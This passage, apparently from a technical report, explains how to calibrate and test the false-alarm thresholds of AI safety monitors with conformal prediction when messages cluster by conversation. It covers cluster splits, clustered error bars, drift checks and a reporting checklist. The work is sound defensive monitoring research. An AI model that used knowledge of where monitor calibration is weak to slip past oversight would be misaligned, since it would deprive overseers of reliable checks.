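| 95% | 90.6% | 95.0% | 1.3 points | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 90% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 1.9 points | 2.2 standard deviations |
| 80% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 2.7 points | 0.4 standard deviations |

Kotte presents the averages as confirmation that the implementation is valid, and they do show that the code picks the right rank. Comparing coverage with the target can also expose some mistakes. When Kotte deliberately calibrated with scores from the wrong stage, coverage fell to 56.6%. But as Noonan points out, the averages do not verify the sampling assumptions behind the original split.

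The standard deviations are more useful. If the 1,500 scores were exchangeable, the original split would be like any other random split, and its coverage would usually fall within the range of the others. At the 95% target, it is far below that range, so the original calibration and test scores were probably not exchangeable. The three rows of the table use the same scores, however, so they are not independent evidence.

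This gap does not prove that clustering was the cause, because the test sentences may have been harder for the model. As a rough comparison, if Kotte had drawn whole documents, and if their sentences had clustered as strongly as those in Noonan's experiment, the standard deviation of test coverage would be about 2.3 points at the 90% target and 1.6 at the 95% target. The shortfall at 90% would be 1.8 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. At 95% it would be 2.8, which clustering alone would seldom produce.

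Kotte also checked for overlap between the calibration and test sets by comparing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every sentence. Only three header lines appeared in both. This rules out copied sentences, but the check could not detect whether different sentences from the same article were in both sets, because their hashes would differ.

Mouzouni's paper on certifying AI agents claims more broadly that exchangeability holds "under random subsampling from any fixed dataset". This is true within that dataset but, as with the shuffled corpus, does not extend to new sources.

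Mouzouni lists hand-picked benchmarks, changes over time and adversarial test questions as three ways exchangeability can fail, but does not list clustering. For mild shifts, Mouzouni suggests giving more weight to calibration inputs that are more common in deployment. Such weighting cannot correct for clustering, because every row gets the same weight if calibration and deployment rows have the same distribution.

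### Splitting by whole clusters

A better check uses test conversations held out from both training and calibration. The developer assigns each whole conversation either to the test set or to the training and calibration data, then confirms that no conversation identifier appears in both. If the independent units are users or templates, the developer splits and checks the data by user or template instead.

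In medical imaging, one patient can supply many scans or slices, so the wrong split can give very misleading results. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* describes an experiment with randomised patient labels, which left nothing real to learn. Neural networks still reached 95% accuracy when slices from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. When each patient's slices were kept in one set, accuracy was 50%, as expected from guessing. The networks had probably learned to recognise individual patients. A single threshold cannot memorise patients, but a random split of rows can still hide the threshold's failure on new patients.

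The information needed for a correct split is often available. A widely used malaria data set from the US National Institutes of Health has 27,558 cell images from about 200 patient slides, and every filename includes the slide's identifier. According to *MalariaNet*, a paper on a small malaria detector, researchers usually split the cells at random anyway, as did the first version of that study.

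He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PathoSafe*, measured how this kind of clustering affects a statistical guarantee, in this case an upper limit on a malaria detector's risk of error when it receives degraded images. Treating cells as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, but it held in only 20% of re-splits that kept slides whole. When they treated slides as the unit, the same calibration data gave a valid limit of 25.2%.

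The second limit is much higher mainly because the researchers had only about 30 calibration slides. For 30 clusters and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality alone requires a margin of 22 percentage points. He et al. add that clustering affected the detector's deployed threshold less than it affected this certificate.

Papers often leave out how the researchers split the data. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a systematic review of AI for dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient. It advises reviewers and editors to treat an unstated split level as a red flag. The same advice makes sense for monitors, because a developer who reports "a random 80/20 split" may have split by message or by conversation.

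The test unit also has to match the label. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, each person has one diagnosis but may have several recordings, which share a voice, a microphone and a room. The paper therefore recommends combining a person's recordings and evaluating conformal prediction once per person.

### Repeating the split

A single split by conversation may give a good or bad result by chance, and repeating the split shows how large this risk is. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses the same risk for calibration sets.

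Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, did this for a radiotherapy planning model that predicts the radiation dose in every voxel, a small cube of the patient's body. Because pooling voxels from different patients would void the guarantee, they calibrated with one score per patient. They randomly divided 100 held-out patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated the split 25 times.

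With a 90% target, the methods' average coverage ranged from 89% to 91%, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Counting ranks for 50 calibration and 50 test patients gives an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The observed spread is therefore what a correct procedure would produce with so few patients. About half of the variance comes from the choice of calibration patients and half from the small test set.

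Randomly dividing patients makes them exchangeable, just as randomly dividing rows makes rows exchangeable. If the threshold is fitted to one score per patient, the average is therefore correct by construction, and the spread is the useful result. If the threshold is fitted to pooled rows, the average is also informative, because splitting by patient does not make pooling valid. Both results apply only to patients like those in the data set, not to a different hospital.

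The 25 splits also reuse the same 100 patients, and running more splits would not add patients. Dividing the standard deviation by √25 would therefore give a false impression that average coverage is known to within about a percentage point. The researchers should report the standard deviation undivided, along with the share of splits that missed the target.

The developer should also show how coverage varies among the held-out clusters, because the overall rate doesn't show whether false alarms are concentrated in some of them. Brodeur and colleagues report a similar breakdown by body region. With one threshold for the whole body, their method covered 99.1% of voxels in the tumour target area, but only 93.5% of those outside both the target and the organs at risk.

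High coverage can also come from a threshold that is too loose to be useful. When Brodeur and colleagues required the prediction intervals to cover every voxel of a patient at once, the intervals covered nearly 100% of voxels, but they were typically 44 to 56 gray wide in a dose range of 80 gray. A test of a monitor's false alarms should therefore also measure the monitor's detection rate.

### Uncertainty of measured coverage

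Even for a fixed threshold, measured coverage is an estimate, and clustered test rows make it less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a clustered standard error for a language model's average score on groups of related questions. The same formula works for coverage if each test row counts as 1 when it falls at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Let N be the number of test rows and ĉ the measured coverage. If cluster j has mⱼ test rows, of which Xⱼ fall at or below the threshold, the standard error is approximately

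√[Σ(Xⱼ − mⱼĉ)²] / N.

Miller writes this as the ordinary variance plus a product for each pair of rows in the same cluster. Adding the terms cluster by cluster gives the shorter form above, which uses the same kind of count as the earlier estimate of the design effect.

For 1,000 independent test rows and a measured coverage of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095. If the rows are clustered with a design effect of 1.95, which Noonan estimated for CoNLL-2003 documents at the 90% level, the standard error rises to 0.0095 × √1.95 = 0.013. The 95% interval for coverage widens from 88.1–91.9% to 87.4–92.6%.

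Accounting for clustering can change whether a threshold appears to meet its target. Suppose the target is 90% and the measured coverage is 87.8%. Treating the rows as independent gives an interval of 85.8–89.8%, so the threshold seems to miss its target. Including the design effect widens the interval to 85.0–90.6%, so the threshold may be on target.

Both intervals describe the coverage of one fitted threshold. Judging whether the calibration procedure achieves the target coverage on average also requires allowing for variation between calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration rows and the same design effect, the combined standard error is about 1.9 points, so a coverage of 87.8% is 1.2 standard errors below the target.

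Small shortfalls are weak evidence against a method. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% at targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. It correctly notes that a result below target does not prove the method invalid, but does mean we cannot claim that the test met the target.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same mathematics problems in different languages. Squaring the ratio of the two errors gives the design effect:

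| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

These figures are for average scores, so they do not predict the design effect for a monitor's threshold. They do show that a reader cannot guess the correction from the number of questions. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third of RACE-H's.

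Tools for this correction are now easy to find. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for language-model evaluation, includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models tested on the same clustered questions. A developer could use a similar method to compare several monitors on the same conversations.

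Rows can also belong to two kinds of cluster at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, has up to 2,700 biography profiles that each answer up to 116 survey questions. A robustness check clusters the standard errors by both profile and question. The estimates do not change, and the large effects remain statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age do not. Messages that share both users and prompt templates would also need two-way clustering.

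*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard intervals, including clustered ones, fail in small evaluations, and favours a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

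If the test set contains no false alarms, the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. The argument used earlier for the highest pooled score gives a usable upper limit instead. If none of 50 independent test conversations contains a false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate for a random message from a random conversation is below 5.8%.

### Signs of failure in operation

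Once the monitor is running, reviewers can mark which flagged messages are harmless. Since almost all traffic is benign, dividing the number of harmless flagged messages by the total number of messages gives a close estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The operator should count how many conversations the false alarms come from. Suppose the monitor scores 50 benign conversations of 20 messages each and raises 50 false alarms, which matches the 5% target. If messages were independent, about 32 of the conversations would contain an alarm, and about one conversation in 400 would contain five or more. If the 50 alarms instead come from ten conversations with five each, the design effect is 4.2. A developer who calibrated on similar conversations but treated every message as independent has overstated the threshold's precision.

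A threshold can be valid even when alarms are concentrated in this way. Hierarchical conformal prediction, for example, would still keep its average guarantee. But the pattern is a reason for the operator to find out how the developer calibrated the monitor and how many conversations the calibration set contained.

A second sign is a large difference in false-alarm rate when the operator calibrates again on different conversations from the same period and applies both thresholds to the same traffic. With 50 conversations of 20 messages, a 5% target and an indicator correlation of 0.3, this difference has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 for independent messages. A change from 4% to 7% would therefore be unremarkable with this correlation but very surprising if the messages were independent.

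### Telling an unlucky calibration from drift

An unlucky calibration gives the wrong false-alarm rate from the first day, and the rate stays near that level as long as traffic does not change. With drift, the rate moves after launch even though the threshold is fixed. The two problems can occur together, but several comparisons help to separate them:

| Comparison | Unlucky clustered calibration | Drift |
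|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, over several months | Rate is off target from the start and roughly stable | Rate changes over time |
| Thresholds from different conversations in the same week | Differ widely | Differ only by the usual sampling error |
| Thresholds from different months | Differ no more than those from the same week | Differ more than those from the same week |
| Refitting with more conversations from the original period | Usually brings the rate closer to target | Does not correct for the new traffic |

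These comparisons have to keep conversations whole. A window of 100 recent messages may contain only five conversations of 20 messages each. With an indicator correlation of 0.3, the window provides about as much information as 15 independent messages at that threshold, so one unusual conversation can look like a change in traffic. To test for drift, the operator can shuffle the dates among whole conversations and see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

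Leong used another kind of control when testing a drift detector for safety classifiers. The detector compares recent scores with a reference sample, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the shift began and the detector raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The detector detected 86.8% of shifts by this standard, compared with a raw detection rate of 91.5%.

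Most of Leong's shifted streams contained harmful prompts, while the reference was benign, so the result is weak evidence about subtle changes in benign traffic. An operator can still run the same control on past traffic from a stable period, with each conversation in its original order. If the detector often raises alarms there, the cause is probably clustering rather than drift.

A mismatch between the calibration source and the deployed traffic is harder to distinguish from an unlucky calibration, because both make the rate wrong from the first day. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied conformal methods for pancreatic cancer to a different group of patients. The best of four methods reached only 85.3% coverage against a 95% target.

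The operator can separate these causes by applying the same threshold to held-out conversations from the original source. If the false-alarm rate is on target there but wrong in deployment, the two populations probably differ. If it is wrong in both, the calibration is the more likely cause. The held-out set needs enough conversations to distinguish a real difference in false-alarm rate from sampling error.

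### Reporting checklist

Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. For a monitor, a complete report would contain:

1. **Target:** the permitted false-alarm rate, and whether it applies to messages or conversations and gives them equal weight.
2. **Independent unit:** the conversation, user, document or template, with the reason for treating these units as independent.
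3. **Scope:** the new sources that the guarantee covers, and the dates and origin of the calibration data.
4. **Sample sizes:** the numbers of clusters and rows used for calibration and testing, with the smallest, median and largest cluster size.
5. **Split:** the identifier used to keep clusters whole, and the treatment of duplicates and shared templates.
6. **Calibration method:** the rank or weighting rule, and the numbers of calibration rows and clusters above the threshold.
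7. **Type of guarantee:** an average over calibration sets, or a stated confidence that the fitted threshold meets the target.
8. **Dependence:** the indicator correlation and design effect at the threshold in use, with a measure of their uncertainty.
9. **Test result:** coverage on held-out clusters with a cluster-robust interval, and the share of clusters that contain a false alarm.
10. **Stability:** the average, standard deviation and worst result over repeated splits by cluster.
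11. **Detection:** the share of harmful messages or conversations that the monitor catches at the same threshold.
12. **Recalibration:** the model and monitor versions tested, and the changes in traffic or software that would require a new threshold.
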